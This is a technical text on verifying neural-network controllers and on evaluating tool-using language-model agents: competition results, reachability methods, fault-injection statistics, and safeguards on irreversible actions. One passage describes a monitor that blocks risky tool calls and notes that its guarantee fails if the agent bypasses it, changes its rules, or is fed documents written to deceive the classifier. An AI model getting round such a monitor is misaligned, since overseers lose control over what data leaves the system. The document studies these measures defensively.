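ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for programs that verify continuous systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its category for neural-network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes to allow curved shapes. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion, while CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network. The fourth tool, immrax, uses boxes and polytopes, which are sets with flat sides.

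The adaptive cruise control benchmark has a car following another one. The starting ranges, in metres and metres per second, are:

| Quantity | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |

The lead car suddenly brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. At the starting speed, this minimum gap is about 52 metres.

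All four tools proved that the controller meets this requirement. The run times were 0.1 seconds for immrax, 0.5 for JuliaReach, 2.9 for CROWN-Reach and 3.2 for CORA.

The test is not very demanding, however. By a rough calculation, if the following car held its speed at 30.2, the gap would shrink from 79 metres to about 67 in the worst case, still well above the requirement. The gap would become too small only after more than six seconds. The proofs therefore show that the controller doesn't do much worse than holding the car's speed, but they don't show that it would brake in time. They also assume a single value for the lead car's braking command, so they don't cover harder braking.

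### What the tools could and could not prove

The next table gives the results of the three tools that modelled the controller as the competition specifies, with an output that stays fixed between readings. "Disproved" means the tool found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight (three controllers) | Proved, 2.4 to 9.0 s | Proved, 2.9 to 7.1 s | Proved, 0.1 to 66 s |
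| Car-like vehicle reaching a goal | Proved, 8.0 s | Proved, 10.5 s | Proved, 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | Unknown, 5.6 s | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits | Disproved, 5.6 s | Disproved, 1.2 s | Disproved, 0.4 s |
| Airplane | Disproved, 6.8 s | Disproved, 6.1 s | Disproved, 1.9 s |
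| Rotating rigid body | Proved, 5.2 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown, 9.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown, 95 s | No result | Unknown, 7.5 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Proved for a smaller start, 227 s | Unknown, 6.5 s | No result |

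Whether a tool returns "unknown" can depend heavily on the size of the starting set. Simulations suggested that the quadrotor's controller was correct, but JuliaReach could prove it only after its developers cut the range of each of the six uncertain variables to a hundredth of its width, which reduced the set's volume to a trillionth. CROWN-Reach proved the controller correct for the full set by splitting it into 1,024 pieces, and the proof took almost an hour. For the pole on a cart, CORA's proof covers 40% of the range of each of four variables, or less than 3% of the volume.

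Nobody solved the spacecraft docking problem. CORA's simulated paths looked stable, but its enclosures grew rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

The twelfth benchmark is a network that every second advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The pilot may choose between several accelerations, and the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. Some tools can't cover every choice, so the organisers allowed two simplifications, in which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe for the middle choice and found a violation for the other. An evaluation based only on typical pilot behaviour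 would have passed an unsafe system. The second simplification picks the worst acceleration one second at a time, so a proof based on it may still not cover the worst sequence of accelerations.

The controller's timing can also change the verdict. The tool immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a counterexample for the single pendulum, which the other three tools proved safe. Its result for the rotating body is unclear because the report's table lists it as disproved but the text lists it as proved.

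*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) gives the results of the 2025 competition, which used the same benchmarks and hardware. A fifth tool, NNV, took part but solved nothing the others couldn't. The four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts in both years, so the progress was in speed. JuliaReach became much faster on several problems after its developers rewrote part of it. Its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and its longest run on the cart with a rotating weight fell from 232 seconds to 66. It became slightly slower on a few others, such as the robot avoiding an obstacle, where its time rose from 5.2 seconds to 7.6.

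All the controllers in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues note that other programs can analyse larger networks in isolation. Control systems are harder to analyse because the network and the motion repeatedly affect each other, which makes errors in the enclosures accumulate.

### A game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe region and finds every state from which a disturbance could drive the system into it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) describes the method as a game in which the control is chosen to keep the system safe and the disturbance is chosen to make it fail. The controller under evaluation is already fixed, so only the disturbance can vary.

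The evaluator first defines a safety margin l(x), which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the robot, this could be its distance to the wall, 2.5 − x. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin along the rest of the path if the system is in state x at time t and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. In short time steps,

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the minimum over disturbances d of V(next state, t + Δt).

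The calculation starts at the final time, where V equals l, and works backwards. If the robot starts at 2, its margin is 0.5. After one step its position is at most 1.1, so the margin is at least 1.4, and the margin stays above 0.5 from then on. The value of the starting state is therefore 0.5. States with a positive value are safe, and the others form the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the worst disturbance leads to failure.

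This recursion resembles the robust Bellman equation, but it takes the smallest margin instead of adding up rewards, and the opponent chooses disturbances instead of probabilities. In continuous time it becomes

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, where H = minimum over d of ∇V · f(x, π(x), d).

Here f gives the system's motion, π is the policy, and ∇V is the direction in which the value increases fastest. The worst disturbance moves the system most strongly against that direction.

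The result covers every starting state at once, and the set can have any shape. But the program stores the value on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lin and colleagues used 101 points for each of three variables, or about a million points, and the calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. Six variables at the same resolution would need about a trillion points. At the same speed per point, the calculation would take up to about 24 days, and storing one four-byte number per point would require more than 4 terabytes. A grid for the quadrotor's 12 variables would be far too large to compute. The grid also introduces numerical errors, which shrink as it gets finer, but a standard solver, unlike a Taylor model, doesn't bound them.

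### When the agent misjudges its own state

The standard method assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues extend it to controllers that act on an estimate, such as one computed from camera images. They assume that the estimate equals the true state plus an error within known limits, and let the opponent choose both the error and the disturbance.

In the robot example, suppose the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.4 metres. The controller moves the robot by −0.5(x + e), where e is the sensor error, so the next position is 0.5x − 0.5e + w. The sensor error can shift the robot by up to 0.2 metres and the disturbance w by another 0.1, so a robot at 2 can end up at 1.3, compared with at most 1.1 without sensor error.

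For a simple controller like this, the evaluator can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues first compute a range that contains every output the network could give for any allowed estimate. They then let the opponent choose any output in that range. The range may include outputs the network would never give, so the result can be too pessimistic, but a proof of safety remains valid.

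They tested the method on an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second and estimates its position and heading from camera images. It must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. They measured the estimation errors on a test set of simulated images and set limits that covered a chosen share of those errors. The method proved the aircraft safe from its starting position when the limits covered 99.68% of the errors, but the same controller was unsafe when they covered 99.7%. The verdict therefore depends on a few of the largest errors in the test set, and the proof does not apply to errors beyond the limits.

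In a second test, a rover had to avoid obstacles in the dark while its position error grew by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Lin and colleagues compared their result with random simulations of 10,000 paths from each grid point, which missed many of the unsafe states. The simulation results had settled after a tenth of the paths, so an evaluator who watched for convergence would have had no reason to suspect that unsafe states were missing.

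Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV on a simplified version of the rover problem. The unsafe set that NNV computed was 1.9 times as large as theirs after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. They attribute the growing gap to the wrapping effect, because this version of NNV's procedure puts a new box around the set at every step. The comparison shows how much boxes can enlarge the computed set on a problem with three variables, where a grid works well, so it doesn't establish that the grid method would beat zonotopes or Taylor models in general.

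### Dividing the space into an interval model

The methods above show only whether a failure is possible, which is of little use if the disturbance has no limit. If the strength of a wind gust follows a normal distribution, for example, it can in principle take any value, so every state is reachable and no controller passes. An evaluator who knows, at least approximately, how likely gusts of different strengths are can instead calculate the probability of failure by converting the system into an interval MDP.

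1. Divide the space of states into cells, and treat everything outside the divided area as a failure.
2. For each pair of cells, find the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first to the second in one step, over all starting points in the first cell.
3. Use these limits as the intervals of the model, and calculate the policy's worst-case value with the method for finite models.

Suppose the robot's disturbance w is now equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. From position 1, the robot moves to 0.5 + w, so its probability of ending up beyond 1 is 0. From position 2, the probability is 0.5. If one cell covers all positions from 1 to 2, the interval for this probability is therefore 0 to 0.5. Dividing the cell at 1.5 gives two narrower intervals, 0 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5.

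Smaller cells give narrower intervals without any new data, as smaller groups of states do in a large finite model. The intervals must also cover every action the policy takes within a cell and any uncertainty about the odds of the disturbance. Even then, the worst-case value can be too low, because the calculation allows a different starting point in the cell on each visit, including points the robot could not have reached from the previous cell.

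An interval model suits systems with few variables, because the number of cells grows with the number of variables as quickly as the number of grid points in the Hamilton-Jacobi method. It is most useful when the operator accepts a small risk of failure, or when the agent runs for so long that enclosures of its path would become too wide. Zonotopes or Taylor models are usually better for a system with many variables and firm limits on the disturbance, because they follow only the states the agent might reach from its starting set.

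## Testing language-model agents that use tools

Evaluators need a list of states to build an interval model and equations of motion to compute a reachable set. They usually have neither for a language-model agent that uses tools. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary language, calls programs such as a database query or a web search, reads their output as text, and decides what to call next. Each decision can depend on everything the agent has read so far, so a state would have to include the whole conversation as well as the contents of the database. Conversations rarely repeat word for word, so evaluators can't count how often one state leads to another.

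Free-text replies also make these agents harder to test. A failed query may return an error code, a paragraph of explanation or half a table, and the agent may react differently to two wordings of the same error.

The agent also behaves partly at random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called temperature is zero, the model should always pick the most probable piece. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this setting wherever a model allowed it, yet repeated runs of the same task often ended differently. They attribute the remaining variation to hardware effects, such as rounding that changes with the load on the provider's servers. A single run therefore shows little about an agent's success rate, even if every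 tool works perfectly.

### Injecting the outcomes of tool calls

Evaluators can list the kinds of outcome a tool call might have and produce each one on purpose, even though they can't list every reply the tool might give. Suppose the migration agent calls a tool to copy a batch of 1,000 records.

| Outcome | What the agent reads | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Success | All 1,000 records copied | The tool copied them all |
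| Timeout | No reply | The tool copied none, some or all of them |
| Partial reply | A list that stops after 400 records | The tool copied them all, but the connection cut the list short |
| Stale reply | A record count from before the call | The tool copied them all, but the count comes from an old cache |
| Wrong reply | All 1,000 records copied | The tool copied the wrong table |

The evaluation then goes as follows.

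1. Choose tasks with a known correct result, and restore the same starting conditions before every run.
2. Put a program between the agent and its tools that can withhold, shorten or replace a reply.
3. Define the test conditions. Each one specifies an outcome, the calls it affects and how often it occurs.
4. Run every task several times under each condition, and just as often without any fault.
5. Report the mean success rate, the rate under each condition and the lowest of these rates. Count irreversible damage separately.

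The evaluator has to decide whether a fault changes only the tool's reply or also what the tool does. If the tool copies records and its reply is then lost, an agent that retries without checking will copy them twice. A test in which a timeout always means the tool did nothing would miss this mistake.

The task should also remain solvable, because every agent scores zero if a fault makes success impossible. If the task can't be solved, the evaluator should instead check whether the agent stops and reports the problem.

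Injecting faults at random measures an agent's average performance across harmless and critical calls. If each of ten calls fails with probability 0.2, about 89% of runs contain at least one fault, but few of those faults may fall on the call that matters most. Evaluators can find that call by choosing where to inject faults. However, five possible outcomes for each of ten calls give almost ten million sequences, so evaluators can test only a small sample.

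### Worst-condition success

Let C be the set of tested conditions and p_c the agent's true success rate under condition c. Then

worst-condition success = minimum over c in C of p_c.

The evaluator doesn't know p_c and estimates it by the share of runs that succeed. On average, the lowest of these shares underestimates success in the worst condition.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once under each of five fault conditions, and none of the faults changes the agent's true success rate of 0.9. The reported worst-condition success is 1 if all five runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so over many such evaluations it would average 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An evaluator who compared that average with the ordinary rate of 0.9 would wrongly blame the faults for the drop. With 20 harmless conditions, the average would be 0.12.

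The minimum selects whichever condition had the worst luck. More runs reduce this effect slowly:

| Runs per condition | Average of the lowest observed success rate (true rate 0.9 in all five conditions) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.86 |

Two agents are therefore comparable on this measure only if the evaluator tests both under the same number of conditions with the same number of runs. To avoid selection bias in the estimate, the evaluator can use one batch of runs to find the condition with the lowest success rate and a fresh batch to estimate the success rate under that condition. The agent's true success rate may still be lower under another condition.

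An evaluator who wants a guarantee can calculate an exact lower confidence limit on the success rate in each condition and report the lowest limit. If the lowest count is 84 successes in 100 independent runs, the 95% lower limit is about 0.77. The evaluator does not need to divide the error allowance among the conditions, because the reported figure can be too high only if the limit for the condition with the lowest true success rate is too high. Repeated runs of a few tasks also provide less evidence about new tasks than the same number of runs on different tasks would, since an agent that fails one task may fail it every time.

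Even a perfect estimate applies only to the tested conditions. The lowest success rate among them may be higher than the lowest among all possible conditions, but never lower. A clear failure under one condition therefore shows that the true worst case is at least that bad, but even success under a thousand conditions puts no lower bound on the agent's performance under the next one. If the evaluator draws the conditions at random from the distribution the agent will face, scenario optimisation can bound the probability of worse conditions, but not how bad they are.

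### Studies of visible and hidden faults

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench set originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier work had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. The agents attempted each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues then changed three things: they reworded the instructions, altered the format of the tools and their data, and injected technical faults with a probability of 0.2. For each change they calculated

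robustness = success rate with the change / success rate without it, capped at 1.

Most models scored close to 1 on robustness to technical faults and format changes. Rewording requests lowered scores more, and the effect varied widely between models. An agent that could recover from a failed tool call might still fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The overall reliability score, which also covers consistency and how well an agent predicts its own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more.

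These scores don't measure the worst case. The overall robustness score averages the three ratios, so ratios of 1, 1 and 0.4 give 0.8. A ratio also doesn't show how well the agent performs. An agent whose success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.72 gets 0.8, while one that falls from 0.5 to 0.45 gets 0.9, even though the first completes far more tasks under faults. Capping the ratios at 1 adds a small downward bias, because when a change is harmless, lucky results are cut to 1 but unlucky ones still lower the average. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score, since an average can hide rare but severe violations.

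Smaller models did much worse in *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, open models with about 8 and 32 billion parameters, four times on each task. Tool noise consisted of errors, irrelevant details, and truncated or misleading replies, while user noise consisted of vague, contradictory or padded instructions. The table gives the larger model's success rates in per cent under clean conditions, then under noise. The last two columns show versions that received further training.

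| Type of task | No further training | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 49.1 → 31.1 | 58.6 → 37.7 | 60.3 → 43.2 |
| Airline | 38.0 → 31.5 | 46.5 → 39.0 | 49.5 → 46.0 |
| Telecom | 28.9 → 26.5 | 43.9 → 39.3 | 45.4 → 43.4 |
| Food delivery | 23.0 → 19.5 | 27.3 → 23.8 | 29.0 → 28.8 |
| In-store services | 26.0 → 14.8 | 30.5 → 17.5 | 32.3 → 22.0 |
| Travel | 7.0 → 5.5 | 9.0 → 7.5 | 9.8 → 9.5 |

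Noise lowered the untrained model's score by 18 percentage points in retail and 2.4 in telecom, though chance could explain the telecom drop over a few hundred runs. Training without noise raised every score, but it widened the gap between clean and noisy results in four of the six groups and narrowed it in none. A better score under clean conditions is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Training with noise narrowed the gap in every group, but the test used the same broad kinds of noise as the training, so part of the gain may not carry over to other faults.

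Noise also nearly doubled the number of tool calls the untrained smaller model made per retail task, from 7.1 to 13.9. Each extra call adds cost and another chance for something to go wrong.

Chen and colleagues combine all the kinds of noise in one score, so the score doesn't show which kind does the most damage. It is also hard to say why their agents lost so much more performance than those of Rabanser and colleagues, because their models were weaker and their noise also included false replies that looked normal.

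Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, studied that difference directly. They used Qwen3-8B and 53 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. For each task they replayed the correct sequence of actions up to the point where the agent looks up an order. They then changed only the reply to that lookup, in one of three ways:

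- an error message replaced the reply
- the order had a false status, such as one that permits a different set of actions
- the order had a payment identifier that belonged to someone else.

The database itself stayed correct, so a second lookup would have returned the correct information. The unchanged replies, plus altered versions wherever a particular change was possible, gave 189 decision points. At each one, Xu and colleagues calculated the model's probability for each of its 17 possible actions (16 tools and a reply to the user), which avoids the sampling error that comes from repeated runs.

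After an error message, the agent became more likely to read the data again in 34 tasks and less likely in two. In most of the others, the probability was already close to 1. The false status was more dangerous. It changed the agent's most likely action 15 times across the injected call and the steps after it. None of these changes led to another lookup, and nine led to a tool that alters the records. The false payment identifier never changed the most likely action.

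Xu and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities could reveal a bad reply. They measured how surprising the text of each reply was, first given only the tool's description and then given the whole conversation. Error messages stood out in all 53 tasks. The false payment identifier stood out in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct one had appeared earlier in the conversation, but in none of the six where it hadn't. The false status, which was the change most likely to trigger a harmful action, did not clearly stand out.

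An evaluator who injects only timeouts and error messages will therefore test the faults that this agent handles best. The test set also needs replies that are well formed but false, especially just before the agent can change something. The evidence for this is limited to one small model, one kind of lookup and only 15 changed actions. Xu and colleagues also measured only the next action under replay, not whether the agent would have completed the task.

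### Irreversible actions on unverified conditions

A false belief matters most when the agent can't undo the action that follows. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated rover that repaired equipment and delivered cargo on the Moon. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, planned the work. Two of the rover's actions were irreversible. Removing a module from a unit with the power on damaged the connector, and handing over cargo locked it in place. Each action had preconditions, such as an empty stand at the destination. The rover classified every precondition as true, false or undecided. A precondition was undecided if the rover hadn't measured it or the measurement was inconclusive.

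The study consisted of 165 full runs over 16 missions. A language model planned 121 of the runs under one of three rules for when the rover may act, and the other 44 used conventional procedures without a language model. Huang and colleagues' rule lets the rover take reversible actions on an assumption, since a mistake wastes only time, but requires it to verify every precondition of an irreversible action. A rule based on an older planner, FF-Replan, allows any action unless the rover knows that a precondition is false. The third rule requires verification before every action.

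| | Verify before irreversible actions | Act unless known to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 58 | 36 |
| Irreversible actions proposed with an undecided precondition | 23 | 21 |
| Of these, carried out without verification | 0 | 21 |
| Irreversible actions carried out with a false precondition | 0 | 8 |

The two groups of runs covered different mixtures of missions. On the four most comparable missions, each rule had 12 ordinary runs, with no hazardous actions under the first rule and two under the second. The other six hazardous actions occurred in runs where the experimenters inserted a premature irreversible action into the plan. Evaluators can insert such actions to test a safeguard without waiting for the model to make a rare mistake. In this study, though, the model made that mistake often, producing 19 of the 23 unverified proposals under the stricter rule.

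Success rates alone would not have shown the difference between the two rules. On nine missions with faults or other complications, the stricter rule succeeded in 25 of 27 ordinary runs and the permissive one in 24. Of the 19 checks before an irreversible action, 17 needed only one label reading, which took 5.7 seconds. But the rover sometimes had to put down its load to read the label, and the median mission took 991 seconds under the stricter rule and 801 under the permissive one.

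Even if the 58 runs were a random sample of future missions, the absence of hazardous actions in them would, by itself, support only an upper limit of about 5% on the chance of such an action per run. Huang and colleagues also prove that the stricter rule never allows an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the language model proposes, provided that the rover's conclusive measurements are correct and its actions have only the listed effects. The proof works because only measurements, not the model's claims or the inventory records, can change what the rover counts as known.

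Real sensors make mistakes, so Huang and colleagues measured how often the assumption fails. In the full runs, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (about 0.7%) were wrong. They then ran a much simpler simulation thousands of times with different error rates. The rule allowed no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%. It allowed two in 1,000 trials at 5% and four at 10%. The simulation treated sensor errors as independent, but a low sun could distort several readings at once.

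The migration agent cannot undo deleting the old database, so it should do so only when the copy is complete. After a timeout, the agent does not know whether it is. An evaluator should therefore record whether the agent checks the copy before deleting anything, as well as whether the migration succeeds. If the copy happens to be complete in every test run and the evaluator records only success, an agent that deletes without checking will look as safe as one that checks.

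### Model checking a language model

If a task is small enough, an evaluator can calculate a language model's success probability exactly. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, treat the model as a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. Their tool takes an MDP of the environment and a precisely stated requirement, and explores the states that the policy can reach, as described earlier for neural networks. In each state, it prompts the model with a description of the task and the possible actions, and converts the answer into an action. If the answer isn't valid, the tool uses a default action or stops with an error. The model checker Storm then calculates the success probability.

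In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake on a grid of 16 squares, four of which are holes. It moves in the intended direction about a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The game ends at the holes and the goal, so the evaluator needs at most 11 prompts to learn the entire policy. The other tasks involve a taxi that must not run out of fuel and a simplified stock market. Gross and colleagues tested open models from the Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families and found that these models generally did worse than agents trained for each task by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

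The calculation requires the model to give the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt, so Gross and colleagues fix the random seed. An exact analysis of a randomising model would need the probabilities of alternative answers, which their software didn't provide. The result applies only to the specific combination of model, prompt, answer converter and seed. Because some agents are sensitive to rewording, an evaluator who edits the prompt should treat the new combination as a new policy and repeat the calculation.

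Gross and colleagues use exact transition probabilities. Once an evaluator has used prompts to find out what the language model does in each state, they could replace those probabilities with intervals and calculate a worst-case value as for any finite model. This wouldn't help with an agent that remembers a long conversation, because the state would have to include the conversation and there would again be too many states.

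### Bounding the risk of a chain of tool calls

An evaluator who can't model the agent can still analyse its tool calls. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor placed between the agent and its tools. Before each call, the monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the call would break a rule, such as a ban on sending confidential data to outsiders. If the bound exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor blocks the call.

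In their main example, an agent removes confidential details from file A with a redaction tool, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to another company. A classifier puts the probability that A is confidential at 0.9 and the probability for B at 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is confidential if

(A is confidential and redaction fails) or B is confidential.

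If these three events were independent, the first part would have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total would be

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the errors may be linked. The redaction tool might fail only on files like A, in which case the first part has probability 0.1. If B is confidential only when the first part is false, the two probabilities add up to 0.3. This is the worst case, because no relationship between the events can give a higher probability. A monitor that blocks calls with a risk of 0.3 or more would stop this call if it used the worst case, but would allow it if it assumed independence.

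The difference can be much larger when the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file. If the runs fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01, but if the tool always misses the same details, the chance is 0.1.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues find the worst case in general by considering every joint distribution of the events that fits the known limits on each event's probability and the rules that describe each tool. For example, a copy of a file is confidential if the original is, and merging two files gives a confidential result if either one is confidential. The exact calculation is a linear program with one variable for every combination of true and false facts. The example has six facts, so it has 64 combinations, but 30 facts would have about a billion.

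The practical version tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For any real distribution, these numbers form a positive semidefinite matrix. Some positive semidefinite matrices don't come from any real distribution, so the calculation also includes cases that cannot occur. The resulting bound can therefore be too high but never too low, just as the enclosures in reachability analysis can be too large but never too small. The evaluator can tighten the bound by stating that certain errors are independent, or that they tend to occur together or apart.

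The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The limits on each probability are correct. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing each tool on representative data and using a Clopper-Pearson upper limit.
- The rules describe correctly how each tool passes on confidential data.
- The agent can't bypass the monitor or change its rules.
- An attacker can't make the tools fail more often than the limits allow.

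The last assumption is hard to meet for an agent that reads documents from strangers, because someone could write a document to deceive the classifier. The allowances for error in the estimated limits also add up along the chain, as they do in an interval MDP.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of computer commands from one benchmark and 377 agent runs from another. They assigned the probabilities at random and kept only tasks small enough for the exact calculation, with at most 12 input facts and rules. The monitor had to block a call whenever the exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

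| | New method | Sampling that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risky calls blocked, first benchmark | 100% | 60% to 70% |
| Share of risky calls blocked, second benchmark | 100% | 79% to 92% |
| Share of blocked calls that were risky | 98% to 100% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds | not reported |

Here "risky" refers to the exact worst-case bound, not actual leaks. The experiment therefore shows that the faster calculation closely matches the exact one on small problems, but not that real classifiers supply correct limits. The new method also made no mistakes on a set of more complex problems with known links between errors, judged against reference values from an older method called Praline. It took 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for Praline.

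Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that all the input files were positively correlated, the chance that at least one was confidential fell. In this case, with a threshold of 0.2, only 61% of the calls that the sampling method blocked were risky, compared with 98% of those that the new method blocked.

Long tasks cause the most trouble. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% probability of being confidential, the worst-case probability that the merged file contains confidential material is 1, which occurs if exactly one file is confidential every time. Under independence, it would be about 0.64. A monitor without information about how the errors are linked would have to use the worst case and block the merged file at any threshold below 1. To get a useful answer, the evaluator would need tighter limits on each file's probability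 or evidence about the links between files.

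## When the real outcome falls outside the range

All the bounds calculated so far depend on the uncertainty set containing the true model. The migration agent's worst-case success rate of 0.80 holds for any odds within the three intervals, but odds outside them could give a lower rate. Coverage accounts for sampling error, but the range can also be wrong because the evaluator counted the wrong things or counted them under the wrong conditions.

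Even a computer-checked proof depends on the model being right. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built a system that explores an unfamiliar computer game, writes down the rules it infers, and proves statements about those rules in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They made two game levels impossible by setting the limit on actions just below the number needed to win. In each of six runs, the system proved that winning would take more actions than the limit allowed, and Lean accepted the proof. But in two of the runs the inferred rules were wrong, and a player with a higher limit could have won in fewer actions than the proven minimum. The levels really were impossible, so the verdict was correct in all six runs, and Lean's check could not reveal which models were wrong. When Pan and colleagues told the system that a shorter win existed, it revised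 its rules and proved the correct minimum in both cases.

### An outcome nobody listed

Suppose an attempt in the retry example can also end in a fourth way, in which the agent reports success but has garbled some of the records. The logs count these attempts as finished. If silent errors make up 5 points of the 0.6 probability of finishing in nature's worst model, the real odds are 0.55 for success, 0.25 for a retry and 0.20 for failure. The success rate is then

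0.55/(0.55 + 0.20) ≈ 0.73,

which is below the certified 0.80.

Collecting more data of the same kind can make the problem worse. Suppose the recorded odds equal the best guess of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but 0.05 of the 0.7 is silent errors. The real success rate is 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81, so the certified 0.80 happens to hold. After 1,000 attempts with the same recorded shares, the exact intervals raise the certified value to 0.84, which is above the real rate. The extra attempts narrow the range around a failure rate that leaves out the silent errors.

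To find these errors, the evaluator needs a record that doesn't come from the agent or its copying tool. Counting the records in both databases would reveal missing or duplicated ones, but not a garbled address. Comparing every field would reveal all of these errors. In this example, about 7% of the attempts logged as finished are silent errors, so a full comparison of 41 randomly chosen ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The evaluator has to do this before anyone deletes the old database. Customers' corrections to their own details would also reveal the errors eventually, but only after the errors had done damage.

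### Situations that the model treats as one

A single state in a model may stand for situations that behave differently. In the retry example, every interruption returns the agent to the same "working" state, so the calculated chance that it is still working after ten attempts was at most about six in a million. But if the agent starts with an expired password in 2% of runs, every attempt in those runs ends in an interruption, and at least 2% of runs are still going after ten attempts. That is more than 3,000 times the calculated limit.

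An evaluator can check whether the Markov assumption holds if the logs keep the order of the attempts. Under that assumption, an attempt that follows five interruptions is no more likely to be interrupted than a first attempt, so the evaluator can compare the two rates. Totals such as "48 interruptions in 240 attempts" don't allow this comparison.

Merging can also hide differences between customers. Suppose half of 1,000 logged attempts ran on the idle server described earlier and half on the busy one. The pooled shares are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the exact intervals put the probability of failure between 0.08 and 0.12. The probability of failure on the busy server is 0.15, which is above that range. A customer whose server is always busy would get a success rate of 0.80, below the certified minimum of 0.84.

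### Conditions that change after the test

The migration agent made its logged attempts on disposable copies of the database. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that simulation can never fully match reality, and that an agent's surroundings and tasks also change while it is in use. A database upgrade, for example, could suddenly change the odds.

Sometimes the agent causes the change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles without human intervention. The failure rate in the test may no longer apply if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. The migration agent could have a similar effect on its server. Its success rate is about 0.94 when the evaluator tests one copy at a time on an idle server, but falls to 0.80 if the operator then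 runs fifty copies at once and they keep the server busy.

Simeone explicitly assumes that the agent cannot modify its environment. An MDP can represent such a change only if the evaluator foresees it and includes the server's load in the state.

An update to the agent, such as a new model version or an additional tool, creates a new policy. This policy may take actions that the old one rarely took, so the logs hold little data on them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, also warns that errors in an agent's model of the world can persist through updates. For example, if developers train the next migration agent on logs that count silent errors as successes, they reward it for making the same errors.

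### Evaluations that reached real systems

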